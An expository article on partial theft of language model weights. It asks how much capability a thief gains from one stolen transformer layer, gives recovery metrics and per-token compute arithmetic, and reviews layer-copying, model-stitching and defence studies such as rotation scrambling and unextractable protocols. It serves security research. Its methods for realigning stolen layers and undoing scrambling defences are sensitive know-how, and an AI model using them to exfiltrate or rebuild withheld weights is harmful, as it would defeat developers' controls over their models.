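# Stealing one layer of an AI model: how much capability fine-tuning recovers, and what defenders can do

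## What stealing one layer means and how recovery is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its abilities depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers the developer adjusts while training the model on large amounts of text. Most current models have billions of weights. Anyone with a full copy of them can run the model without the developer and train it further for purposes the developer would refuse. Companies therefore keep the weights of their most capable models secret, and a small research field studies how a thief might copy them out of a data centre and how to prevent this.

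That field mostly treats theft as all or nothing, but a real thief may get only part of a model, in the simplest case one layer. Whether such a loss is serious depends on how much of the model's ability the thief can recover by building the rest around the stolen part, and on how much computing that takes. Few experiments address this question directly, and those that come close are easy to misread.

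### Weights, architecture and layers

A model's architecture is the number, type and size of its layers. It doesn't include the weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training, and an architecture with random weights produces noise. Nearly all current language models use the same broad architecture, the transformer. An input embedding turns each token into a list of numbers, and a stack of similar blocks, the layers, then revises that list step by step. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. An output layer turns the final list into a score for every possible next token.

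One layer of Qwen2-1.5B, for example, has about 46.8 million parameters, out of about 1.5 billion in the whole model, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 28 layers that uses a list of 1,536 numbers for each token. The attention part of a layer has two matrices of 1,536 by 1,536 and two of 1,536 by 256, about 5.5 million weights in all. The feed-forward part has three matrices of 1,536 by 8,960, or 41.3 million weights. Biases and scaling add about five thousand more parameters.

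The embedding has one row of 1,536 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, plus some padding rows that the developers added for their training set-up. The technical report gives 151,646 tokens, while a copy of the configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists 151,936 rows. A table in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) has the same row count for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a successor of the same shape. That makes 233 million weights. To save weights, Qwen2-1.5B uses this matrix as both the input embedding and the output layer, which engineers call tying.

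| Part of Qwen2-1.5B | Weights (millions) | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention part of one layer | 5.5 | 0.4% |
| Feed-forward part of one layer | 41.3 | 2.7% |
| One whole layer | 46.8 | 3.0% |
| All 28 layers | 1,310 | 84.9% |
| Embedding, which is also the output layer | 233 | 15.1% |

These sums agree with the totals from Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the model, which are 1.54 billion parameters overall and 1.31 billion outside the embedding. One table in the technical report gives the second figure as 1.2 billion, which does not fit the report's own configuration. A thief who steals one layer therefore gets about 3% of the weights, and one who steals the embedding gets as many weights as five layers contain.

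In larger models, a single layer is usually a smaller share of the model but a larger file. Qwen2-72B, from the same family, has 80 layers, each with about 878 million weights, or 1.2% of the model. Its embedding and output layer are separate matrices and together make up 3.4%. At 16 bits per weight, a common format for uncompressed models, one layer takes up about 94 megabytes in the small model and about 1.8 gigabytes in the large one.

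### How a theft ends up partial

The simplest way for a thief to end up with only part of a model is an interrupted transfer. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, distinguish leaks by speed. A leak that runs for days or weeks gives the defender's response team time to notice and stop it, in which case the thief keeps whatever has already been transferred. They also describe a fast attack in which 10,000 compromised servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. If some of those servers fail to deliver, the thief's copy is missing their shares of the weights.

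A thief may also break into a machine that never held the whole model. Operators often split a large model across several machines, and in one common arrangement each machine holds a run of consecutive layers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) builds on this arrangement for a network of volunteers who train a model together without any of them holding all of it at any moment.

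Attackers can steal some parts of a model without a break-in. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that inferred a model's exact output layer from its answers to ordinary queries. An attacker with physical access to a device can also try to read weights from its power use, but *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) reports that past attempts recovered only a few weights, typically in the layers nearest the input.

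The method of theft largely determines which part of the model the thief gets. An intruder with free access to the files can choose which part to send out first, whereas someone using the public interface can get only the output layer, if anything.

### Three situations that are easy to confuse

Suppose the thief has only one layer and knowledge of the architecture. The host model, into which the thief puts the stolen layer, is then an untrained network. For Qwen2-1.5B, about 97% of the host's weights start out random. The thief has to do most of the original training again, for which Alibaba used 7 trillion tokens of text, and the layer can help only by shortening it. A thief could plausibly know the architecture. Developers of open models publish it, and *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* examines how to infer it through a restricted interface.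 In the volunteer network of Long and colleagues, the architecture and the training data can both be public while the full set of weights stays inaccessible.

A thief who also has a related trained model is in a much better position. The clearest example is when a company fine-tunes a public model (trains it further) on private data. The thief downloads the public base, replaces one layer with the stolen one and continues from there. Nearly all the resulting model's ability was already publicly available. Only the difference between the public base and the private version is secret, and one layer carries part of that difference. A smaller sibling or an older version of the stolen model could also serve as host, though the stolen layer would fit less well.

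In the reverse case, a thief has everything except a few layers. The surrounding weights are the originals, so training only has to replace the missing layers.

All three can be called partial theft, but a result about one does not carry over to another without an argument, because a layer's usefulness depends on the layers around it. Each layer computes on the output of the layers before it. In an untrained host, that output is unlike anything that occurred during the original training, so the stolen weights do nothing useful until the rest of the network has adapted to them. The same layer works immediately between its original neighbours. If an experimenter deletes one of 28 layers, retrains briefly and recovers 98% of the original score, that does not show that the layer is worth 2% of the model, or one twenty-eighth of it, to someone who has only that layer.

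A thief can always discard weights, so having more of the same model never makes recovery harder if all else is equal. If recovery is hard for a thief who lacks only a few layers, it is therefore at least as hard for one who has only a single layer. But if recovery is easy for the first thief, it may still be hard for the second.

A simple count of stolen weights can also mislead. Long and colleagues' system changes a model's weights at intervals so that the whole model keeps working, but pieces taken at different times no longer fit together. When they combined mismatched pieces into a model with every layer present, as a thief might, repairing it took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch.

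### Recovered share and training saved

Two measures cover what a thief gains. The recovered share applies when the amount of training is fixed:

recovered share = (score after recovery − baseline score) ÷ (original model's score − baseline score)

The baseline is the score of the same host after the same training without the stolen weights. In an invented example, the original model scores 70 on a test, a host trained for a week without stolen weights scores 30, and the same host trained for a week with the stolen layer scores 34. The layer has recovered 4 of the 40 points between the baseline and the original model, or 10%. The formula also works for measures on which lower is better, such as the loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token), because the signs cancel. A negative result means that the thief would have done better without the layer.

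Training saved turns the question round and fixes the score. It is the data or computing that the thief no longer needs, thanks to the stolen weights, to reach a given level. If the host needs 100 billion tokens to reach a score of 40 on its own and 90 billion with the stolen layer, the layer has saved 10 billion tokens, or 10%. (These numbers are invented too.)

The recovered share and the percentage saved can disagree, mostly because of the thief's budget. Given enough data and computing, the host without stolen weights catches up with the original. The recovered share then becomes one tiny number divided by another and loses its meaning, even though the theft may have saved months of work. For a thief with little computing, the recovered share is the better guide, because a distant score stays out of reach whatever percentage is saved. A recovered share is therefore close to uninformative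 unless the training budget is reported with it.

Long and colleagues use a measure related to training saved, called the excludability ratio. It is the computing a thief needs to produce a model as good as the original, including the computing used to take part in the network and collect the pieces, divided by the computing used for the original training. A low ratio is bad for the defender. Counting training tokens alone, their figure of at least 60% corresponds to a saving of at most 40%. The ratio takes the original developer's computing as its baseline, but a thief with a good public model to start from, or a more efficient training method, could need far less than that even without the theft. The stolen weights should then be credited only with any further reduction.

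### What a fair test needs

An experiment on a stolen layer needs the original model as a ceiling and a baseline for how capable the thief's model would have been without the stolen layer. One control is not always enough to establish that baseline.

Reporting recovery as a share of the secret model's score can credit a stolen layer with ability that the model it was put into already had. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam over many subjects, Yang and colleagues report 56.5 for Qwen2-1.5B and 45.4 for the smaller Qwen2-0.5B. Suppose Qwen2-1.5B were secret and Qwen2-0.5B public, and a thief put one layer of the larger model into the smaller one, trained the combination for a while and measured 45. The thief could claim that a layer amounting to 3% of the secret model had recovered 80% of its score. But the layer would have contributed nothing, since the public model scored as much before the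 theft. This measure overstates the layer's contribution more when the public model is stronger.

Running the same host through the same training, with random weights in place of the stolen layer, helps separate the stolen layer's contribution from that of the host and the training. The training data, the number of steps and the layers allowed to change must all match, or a difference in training could be mistaken for a difference in weights. Brown and colleagues ran this kind of control for a whole model in their study of the theft of a heavily compressed copy, which the thief repairs with further training. They gave Qwen2-1.5B with entirely random weights the same repair training, using 1 billion tokens, or roughly 0.01% of the original training data. It scored 25.6 on MMLU, which is about chance, while the original model scored 56.5. On this test, the repair training alone added no measurable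 ability, so any score well above 25.6 must come from the stolen weights.

Their second measure, loss on ordinary web text, gives a less clean picture. After training, the randomly initialised control had a loss of 6.07, against 3.28 for the original model. Guessing evenly among 151,936 tokens would give a loss of about 11.9, so the control had learned a good deal about language from its billion tokens, even though its exam score did not reflect this. The share of capability recovered therefore depends on the score used, and an exam that only a fairly capable model can pass will show zero recovery for a long stretch of training in which the model is improving.

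Random weights are a sufficient control when the host is untrained, because its own weights are random too. With a trained host, they can make the theft look more successful than it was. Replacing a working layer with random weights damages the host, and the stolen layer may merely damage it less. Suppose that the original model scores 70, the intact host scores 60, the host with a random layer scores 50 after some training, and the host with the stolen layer scores 58 after the same training. Measured from the random-layer host, the recovered share is 8 points out of 20, or 40%. Measured from the intact host, it is minus 2 points out of 10, or minus 20%, because the host scores higher without the stolen layer. The comparison must therefore include the intact host, ideally both as it stands and after the same extra training, because that training may improve it without the stolen layer.

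One stolen layer out of 28 may shift a score by only a point or two, and two training runs that differ only in their random starting numbers can produce scores about that far apart. Comparing a single run with the stolen layer to a single run without it is therefore weak evidence of how much the layer helps.

### An untested assumption and a condition for success

Brown and colleagues state in their threat model that partial theft is "far less valuable than full exfiltration", but they do not test this. They moved a single layer from one model to another only to see whether a thief could undo a defence that scrambles weights. Because of this assumption, they count an attack as a failure in their risk estimates if the defender detects it before the whole model has left. Rinberg and colleagues use a stricter criterion in the formal game with which they analyse their defence, where the attacker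 wins only by reconstructing every bit of the secret.

This simplification is reasonable for their purposes, because both groups study how fast a complete model can leave a server, and a thief with 3% of the weights plainly has much less than a thief with all of them. But "much less" could mean anything from almost nothing to a sizeable saving on the cost of training, and a defender who has stopped a transfer halfway needs to know where in that range the loss falls.

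The appendix of the same paper by Brown and colleagues contains a definition of success that suits partial theft better. The thief has to stay under the level of outgoing traffic that would raise an alarm, and has to finish within a time limit. Beyond that, two things must hold of the finished model. Its score must reach a set threshold, and the total computing that went into it must stay below a set fraction of what the original training cost. The total includes compressing the weights, lining up the stolen pieces with one another and all the fine-tuning afterwards. In symbols:

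score ≥ τ and total computing < γ × original training computing, with γ less than 1

Brown and colleagues leave the threshold τ and the fraction γ open, which is fair because both depend on who the thief is. A state with its own data centres might be glad to save half the cost of training, but the theft would be useless to a criminal group with a few rented machines unless γ were tiny.

The condition is hard to meet for a thief who starts with one layer and an untrained host. If γ is 10%, the stolen 3% of the weights must remove the need for more than 90% of the original training. The mismatched pieces in the experiment by Long and colleagues would meet it only if γ were above 60%.

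However, the condition contains no baseline, which is a problem when the thief starts with a trained host. Anyone who downloads Qwen2-0.5B already meets a threshold of 45 on MMLU without training or stealing anything. For the condition to measure the value of stolen weights, τ has to be higher than the score the same thief could reach without them on the same budget.

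## Keeping the stolen layers and retraining the rest

A thief who puts one stolen layer into an untrained model can reduce the compute needed to train it in two ways. The thief can leave the stolen layer unchanged, which saves a little compute on every token. The layer may also help the rest of the model learn faster, so that training takes fewer tokens. The saving per token can be calculated, but whether training takes fewer tokens has to be tested by experiment.

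### What one layer saves on each token

Engineers usually estimate that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Training then works backwards from the error in the prediction. At each layer, it uses two operations per weight to calculate how the error depends on the layer's input, which is needed to update the layers below. It uses two more to calculate how the error depends on the layer's own weights, which is needed to update them. For Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.54 billion weights and was trained on 7 trillion tokens, the total is about 6.5 × 10²² operations.

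Freezing a layer means keeping its weights fixed during training. This removes only the two operations that go into updating the weights, because the error still has to pass through the layer to reach the ones below. For one of 28 equal layers, the saving per token is therefore

1/28 × 2/6 = 1/84, or about 1.2%.

If the stolen layer is the first one and nothing below it is learning, the error doesn't have to pass back through it either, and the saving doubles from about 1.2% to about 2.4%. A thief with only the first layer can't count on this, because the input embedding below it starts out random and has to learn. Both figures leave out the output layer, which does about 15% of the arithmetic in this model. Including it lowers them to 1.0% and 2.0%.

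The compute saved grows in proportion to the number of frozen layers. A thief who froze 14 of the 28 layers would save about 17% per token, or 33% if those were the lower 14 and the embedding was frozen too. Both savings are far below the cut of more than 90% that Brown and colleagues' condition for success requires when γ is 10%, so any large gain has to come from faster learning.

### Image models rebuilt from their lower layers

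Qaiss and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this kind of theft, in a study of whether an attacker can read a model's weights from a device's power use. They attacked three image classifiers: a small convolutional network with 8 layers and about 550,000 weights, VGG-11 with 11 layers and 9.7 million weights, and ResNet-18 with 21 layers and about 11 million weights. Each layer in these models is a single set of filters or a single matrix, much simpler than a transformer layer. All three sort small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard data set, into ten classes with 84% to 93% accuracy.

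Qaiss and colleagues simulated the attack. They calculated from the known weights what noise-free measurements would show, then tried to recover the weights from those measurements, starting with the layer nearest the input. Deeper layers were much harder to recover. In VGG-11, the second layer took 500 measurements and the fifth took 5,000. In ResNet-18, the attack still failed at the second-to-last layer after 200,000 measurements and more than $5,000 of computing. An attacker who runs out of measurements or money therefore gets only the lower layers.

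To measure how much training the recovered layers save, the researchers kept them, reset all the others to random values and trained the result on up to 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. They then counted how many labelled images the rebuilt model needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. All three models needed substantially fewer images as more layers were recovered.

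They also tested whether the rebuilt models could help an attacker fool the original. An adversarial example is an image with changes that are too small to matter to a person but make a model misclassify it. An attacker can design such images on a copy and then try them on the original. This worked more often when the rebuilt model shared more layers with the original. With few shared layers, the success rate came close to that of an ordinary substitute trained without stolen layers. Stolen layers can therefore help an attacker in a way that accuracy scores don't measure, because a model that shares them also tends to share the original's mistakes.

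These results may not carry over directly to language models. The layers of a transformer are all the same size, so a given number of stolen layers makes up a different share of the weights than in the small network, where the first layer has 864 weights, or 0.2% of the total, and the first four of the eight layers together have only about 12%. The lowest layers of image models are also unusually easy to replace. Yosinski and colleagues describe in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) how networks trained on photographs tend to learn similar detectors for edges and patches of colour in their first layer, whatever the data set. A thief could take such detectors from a public model. Qaiss and colleagues measure the benefit of the stolen layers against a substitute trained from scratch, and the benefit would probably be smaller against a substitute with public lower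 layers.

The thief in this experiment also has labelled images from the data set used to train the original model. Anyone with all 50,000 of them can train a ResNet-18 from scratch on one graphics card in hours, which costs far less than the simulated attack. The stolen layers matter when labels are scarce, as they might be for medical images. Language models learn from plain text, in which the next word serves as the label, so a thief who wants to rebuild one is short of computing power rather than labels. The saving in labelled images is therefore little evidence of how much computing the stolen layers of a language model would save.

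Noise limits the attack, but it doesn't change the finding about how useful the layers are. When Qaiss and colleagues added noise at a level they estimated from earlier physical measurements, the attack used over 12 million measurements and recovered only 34% of the weights in the first layer of another image model, EfficientNet-B0, and under 2% in the second. An intruder who copies files from a server avoids this problem because the files contain the exact weights.

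### Language models built from copied layers

For language models, the best evidence comes from research on building small models from the layers of larger ones to save computing. *Pre-training Small Base LMs with Fewer Tokens* (Sanyal, Sanghavi and Dimakis, 2024) describes one such method, called Inheritune. The researchers took the first 13 of the 26 layers of OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model trained on 1 trillion tokens, along with its embedding and output layer. They then trained this half-model for eight passes over 1 billion tokens, which took less than half a day on a single graphics card. Because the half-model also needs less computing per token, this training took roughly 0.4% of the computing used to train the original.

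The paper reports that the half-model reached 89% of the original's average accuracy on nine tests and 94% of its score on the MMLU exam. These percentages overstate how much capability the half-model recovered, because they include what a model gets by guessing. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25, the original OpenLLaMA-3B scored 27.2 and the half-model 25.7. PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two possible answers per question, is more informative because the original does well on it. The original scored 75.0 and the half-model 56.5, where guessing gives 50, so the half-model had about a quarter of the original's lead over chance. MPT-1.3B, a public model of similar size trained from scratch on 200 billion tokens, scored 71.4. On WinoGrande, another test with two options, the half-model scored less than two points above chance and the original more than twelve.

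So a thief with half of the layers, plus the embedding and the output layer, would recover little of the model's capability with this much training. Increasing the training data from 1 billion to 50 billion tokens only raised the half-model's MMLU score from 25.67 to 25.71, although the original model also scores low on MMLU, so the test can't show much improvement.

A later version of the paper, retitled *When Attention Collapses*, reports better-controlled experiments with a larger relative training budget. Sanyal and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2, a design OpenAI published in 2019, on a public collection of web text. They then built shallower models from the first layers of each and trained these for the same 100,000 steps as the originals, or about 39 billion tokens for the medium size and 13 billion for the other two. As a baseline, they trained shallow models of the same size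 from random weights. In one variant, they copied only half as many layers and used each twice to reach the same depth. The table gives the loss on held-out text.

| Original model | Host | No copied layers | Half as many copied layers, each used twice | All layers copied | No copied layers, twice the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, 24 layers: 2.81 | 16 layers | 2.86 | 2.83 (8 copied) | 2.81 (16 copied) | 2.83 |
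| GPT-2 Large, 36 layers: 2.85 | 18 layers | 2.97 | 2.89 (9 copied) | 2.80 (18 copied) | 2.84 |
| GPT-2 XLarge, 48 layers: 2.65 | 24 layers | 2.69 | 2.64 (12 copied) | 2.64 (24 copied) | 2.62 |

Copied layers helped in every row. In GPT-2 Large, 9 copied layers closed two thirds of the gap between the baseline and the original, and 18 closed more than the whole gap. These shares are very high because the gap was small. The originals had no more training than the hosts, and after so little training their extra depth hardly improved them. An original trained on trillions of tokens would perform much better, so the gap would be larger.

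Copied layers look less valuable when measured by the training they save. In GPT-2 Medium, 8 copied layers helped about as much as doubling the training of a host without them. In GPT-2 Large, 9 copied layers helped less than doubling the training, and 18 helped more. In GPT-2 XLarge, a host without copied layers did better than both hosts that had them once it had twice the training. Stealing between a quarter and two thirds of the layers therefore saved around half of the training tokens. The GPT-2 Large host with 18 copied layers also used roughly half as much compute as the original model's training, so it would meet Brown and colleagues' condition only if γ were above about 50%.

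Copied layers also gave slightly higher scores on practical tests. Sanyal and colleagues averaged five tests of language and reasoning for a second set of models, trained on a cleaner collection of text. A 16-layer host scored 46.8 from a random start and 48.1 with copied layers, while the original 24-layer GPT-2 Medium scored 47.7.

In another of the paper's baselines, Sanyal and colleagues used no layers from the original model. For GPT-2 Large, they trained a nine-layer model from scratch, doubled it to 18 layers by using each layer twice, and trained it again. It reached a loss of 2.87, slightly better than the 2.89 of the host with nine layers from the original. For the other two sizes, the model built from scratch was behind by only 0.01. At this scale, copying layers from a deeper, better model seems to have helped about as much as first training a shallow model with the same number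 of layers. A thief without the copied layers can get the same head start by using about 50% more computing.

*PanGu-π Pro* (2024) found a similar advantage in larger models. A model with 1 billion parameters reached a lower loss when it started from selected weights of a 7-billion-parameter model than when it started from random weights. The researchers selected the layers by testing how well the large model performed when it skipped some of them. Thieves who never had the complete model can't run this test and have to work with whatever layers they stole.

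### Stolen layers among random neighbours

In all these small language models, every layer is a copy, and most layers are still next to their original neighbours. Even the variant that uses each layer twice breaks the original order only once, in the middle, where the sequence starts again. A thief with one layer lacks this advantage, because in a 28-layer model the stolen layer would get its input from, and pass its output to, layers with random weights.

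Sanyal and colleagues ran one experiment of this kind. They copied layers 16 to 24 of a trained GPT-2 Medium, more than a third of its layers, into the same positions in a new model of the same size and gave layers 1 to 15 random weights. After 100,000 training steps of about 50,000 tokens each, this model was clearly worse than one trained entirely from scratch, so its recovered share was negative.

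These were late layers, which the paper finds less useful than earlier ones, so the result doesn't prove that every stolen layer does harm when the layers around it are random. But their position may not fully explain the harm. In a separate test with GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, Sanyal and colleagues built a four-layer model entirely from the last four and got a loss of 3.23, against 3.25 from a random start. So late layers had little effect when they made up the whole model, even though they did harm on top of random ones. The two tests used different models, so this is only a hint, but it fits an older finding about image networks.

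In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski and colleagues asked how general the features in each layer are. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018) builds on their method, which it describes as copying the first *n* layers of a trained network into a new one, freezing them, giving the remaining layers random weights and training those on a different task. The control trains the remaining layers on the original task instead.

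That control is very close to partial theft, since the thief also wants the rest of the network to relearn the task the stolen layers were trained for. Yosinski and colleagues found that cutting a network in the wrong place makes it hard to retrain, even though the frozen layers are exactly right for the task. Neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training, and once the upper layer is removed, retraining above the frozen lower layer may not find an equally good replacement. This effect, which they call co-adaptation, surprised them because they had expected only that higher layers would be too specialised for a new task.

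They also found that if the copied layers keep training with the rest, a network that starts with almost any number of them can end up better than one that starts with none, even after long further training. Letting the stolen layer train avoids the damage that freezing it can cause when it is separated from layers it was trained with, but gives up the saving of about 1.2% per token that freezing provides. In all the language-model experiments described here, the copied layers were free to change, so their gains come entirely from faster learning.

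Co-adaptation also seems to operate inside transformer layers. Sanyal and colleagues copied only the attention parts of 16 layers into a GPT-2 Medium host and improved its loss by 0.02 over a random start. Copying only the feed-forward parts improved it by 0.01. Copying both improved it by 0.05 or 0.06, depending on whether some small scaling weights were also copied, which is more than the sum of the separate gains. If the parts of a layer are more useful together, a thief who gets scattered fragments of many layers may gain less than the number of stolen weights suggests.

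### One layer and the thief's budget

No published experiment appears to have measured how much one exact transformer layer helps an otherwise random model, let alone on several training budgets. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues stole a single layer from commercial models through the public interface, but left its further use to future work. The term "partial stealing" does not always refer to weights. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a study of how researchers design and evaluate model-stealing attacks, uses it for copying only one of a model's behaviours by collecting its answers, and leaves open whether this is always a threat.

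The GPT-2 results allow a rough estimate of how much training one copied layer replaces. Nine copied layers lowered the GPT-2 Large host's loss by 0.08, or about 0.009 per layer if each contributed equally. Doubling the host's training without copying any layers lowered its loss by 0.13. If every doubling lowers the loss by a similar amount, one layer's 0.009 is equivalent to about 5% of the training tokens. The same calculation gives about 4% for GPT-2 XLarge and 8% for GPT-2 Medium, but the published losses have only two decimals, so the Medium figure could easily be off by a third.

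This estimate could be too low, because 12 copied layers did as well as 24 in GPT-2 XLarge, so the first few may contribute more than an even share. But it seems more likely to be too high. It is based on hosts in which all the layers were copies, whereas a lone layer has no original neighbours, and the one test with random neighbours came out negative. A saving of a few per cent of the tokens is probably near the upper end of what a thief can expect, and zero is quite possible.

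On a small budget, even a head start of a few per cent would be useless, because the thief would still lack nearly all of the training. The half-model from OpenLLaMA-3B, with 13 original layers and 0.4% of the original computing, stayed close to chance on most of the harder tests. A thief with only one of those layers is in a worse position. Brown and colleagues' control with random weights also stayed at chance on MMLU after training on a billion tokens.

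A thief with a large training budget could save a noticeable amount of work by using the stolen layer, but would also need it less. Longer training narrows the advantage of a good start. With GPT-2 XLarge, the host without copied layers overtook the others after twice as many steps. In a longer run of 200,000 steps with GPT-2 Medium, Sanyal and colleagues found that a host with 18 copied layers still matched the full 24-layer model (2.86 against 2.87). They don't report results for a randomly initialized host of the same size in that run, so it doesn't show how much of the head start remained.

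For Qwen2-1.5B, a 5% saving would be 350 billion of the 7 trillion training tokens. The thief would still have to train on the other 6.65 trillion, and anyone who can afford that could nearly afford to train the whole model without stealing anything.

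## Placing a stolen layer in another trained model

A thief who already has a trained relative of the secret model, such as a smaller sibling or its public base model, can replace part of that relative with the stolen layer to try to improve it. This works only if the stolen layer is compatible with the layers around it and contains something the host model lacks.

### Why a layer from another model does not fit

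A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. It encodes a fact about the token, such as that it is a plural noun, as a pattern across many of those numbers, which researchers call a direction. A model's directions depend largely on chance, because training starts from random weights and many arrangements work equally well. Two models can therefore encode the same information along different directions, in which case a layer from one computes nonsense in the other.

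Qwen2.5-1.5B represents each token as a list of 1,536 numbers. If someone shuffles the positions in that list and rearranges all the model's weights to match, the model still gives exactly the same answers, but its layers no longer work in the unshuffled model. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) makes the same point about image models. In models of different sizes, the lists also differ in length. Qwen2.5-0.5B uses 896 numbers per token, so a matrix from the larger model has the wrong shape.

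### Model stitching

A small trained map can translate between the two sets of directions. Researchers call this model stitching. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015 as a way to compare networks, and Bansal and colleagues developed it further. They join the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another, freeze both parts, and train only a simple connecting layer between them. Their measure of success is the stitching penalty:

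stitching penalty = loss of the stitched model with the best connecting layer − loss of the intact host

The host here is the network that supplies the upper layers. A negative penalty means that the new layers improve it.

Experiments on image models suggest that a thief could reuse stolen layers in another trained model. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and found that stitching them together at any depth raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points. Stitching the lower layers of a network trained on 25,000 images into one trained on 10,000 improved the weaker network's accuracy. Layers from wider networks and from networks trained for longer also improved weaker hosts.

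However, a good score after stitching doesn't always mean that the transplanted layers contributed anything. Bansal and colleagues also stitched the lower layers of an untrained network into a trained one. The penalty was high when they replaced many layers but low when they replaced only the first few, so the connecting map and the rest of the host could make up for a few useless layers at the bottom. When everything above the transplanted layers could also train, the score sometimes didn't distinguish trained layers from random ones. A thief who fine-tunes the whole host after inserting a stolen layer also trains everything above it, so a high final score would be weak evidence that the layer helped.

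Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, worked with small image networks and found that they could stitch a late layer of one network to a much earlier point in another and still get high accuracy. They suggest that the connecting map produces a representation that the host doesn't normally use but that happens to work. A successful stitch therefore doesn't prove that the layer does the same job in the host as in its original model.

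### Larger language models stitched to smaller ones

In the closest test with language models, *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) joined a smaller and a larger model from each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. The join was near the middle for Pythia and GPT-2 and about three quarters of the way up for Gemma 2. The table gives the loss on web text when the larger model supplies the lower layers and the smaller one supplies the upper layers. The last column gives the recovered share, with the intact smaller model as the baseline.

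| Larger model (source of layers) | Smaller model (host) | Larger model alone | Host alone | Stitched model | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Pythia 70M | 3.14 | 3.60 | 4.21 | −133% |
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Small | 2.77 | 3.07 | 3.35 | −93% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 | −131% |

In every case, the smaller model performed better unmodified. Using the larger model's upper layers didn't help either. GPT-2 Small's lower layers combined with GPT-2 Medium's upper layers had a loss of 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 Small's 3.07, and the other two pairs did worse than their smaller model. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the combination, because the two models use their internal lists too differently for a simple map to carry over the stronger model's full ability.

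These figures probably understate what a determined thief could get. Chen and colleagues trained the maps to reproduce the other model's internal numbers, which takes less compute than training them to predict text, and they did no fine-tuning afterwards. Bansal and colleagues trained their connecting layers on the task itself, which may partly explain why better layers improved their weaker hosts. The difference in list length is harder to get around, because everything a large model's layer receives and returns has to fit the shorter lists of a narrower host. When Chen and colleagues converted the larger model's internal numbers into the smaller model's format and back, then let the larger model continue, its loss rose by 1.4% for GPT-2, 4.7% for Pythia and 13% for Gemma.

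A thief with one layer from the middle of a model would also need two translations, one into the layer and one out of it, while these experiments needed only one. But a single foreign layer leaves most of the host model intact, so it can do less damage than half a foreign model.

### One layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B in a smaller model

Brown and colleagues transplanted part of a single layer while testing a defence that scrambles a model's weights by rotating them at intervals. A thief can undo much of the scrambling by calculation, but must still turn the result into working weights. To see how much training that takes, the researchers put attention weights from one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B into the corresponding layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B. They froze everything else and trained only the connecting maps, which they call rotations. The maps reached a good alignment within tens of training steps, and the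 model's performance on MMLU recovered.

This result is weaker evidence for the thief than it sounds, because the experiment moved much less than a layer. The procedure in the paper's appendix transfers only the query and key matrices, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, these hold about 2.8 million weights, or 6% of a layer and 0.2% of the model. The procedure does not transfer the much larger feed-forward part of the layer.

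Brown and colleagues also replaced only two matrices, which contain roughly 0.9 million of the host's 494 million weights, so the host kept nearly all of its own ability throughout. If the replacement lowers the host's MMLU score and a little training restores it, the new weights no longer hurt performance, but only a score above the intact host's would show that they added any ability.

Brown and colleagues describe no control with random query and key weights, and such a control could change the interpretation considerably. A map between lists of 1,536 and 896 numbers has about 1.4 million entries, more than the 0.8 million in the host's own query matrix. The printed procedure has no step that restricts the maps to true rotations. If training can adjust all the entries freely, the map could in principle learn to produce a suitable matrix from almost any starting weights. The training took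 only tens of steps, which makes it less likely that the maps learned everything from scratch, but training could also be this short if the exchange had barely reduced the host's performance. Running the same test with random weights would separate these explanations, as would results for more layers. Brown and colleagues report on only one layer and don't give its position.

They describe the outcome as recovering performance for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the larger model. But they did not run the last step of their plan, in which the thief moves the realigned weights back into the larger model. That step also assumes that the thief has the rest of the larger model. The thief would use the smaller model to repair stolen pieces one at a time, and would need all of them to recover the larger model's ability. The experiment is therefore relevant to a thief who collects a whole model in disguised fragments,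 but it is weak evidence about a thief who has a single layer.

Brown and colleagues also tried to realign every layer at once, without a helper model, and found this much harder. Realigning a single layer is probably easier because the layers around it in the host already work, so the error in the host's predictions shows clearly how to adjust the maps. If every layer is misaligned, no part of the network gives the rest a reliable signal. Repairing mismatched pieces took a lot of resources in the experiment by Long and colleagues, which fits this explanation.

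### Layers from two versions of the same base model

No connecting map is needed if the host and the secret model both come from the same public model and neither has changed much since. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so both models still use nearly the same directions as the public model.

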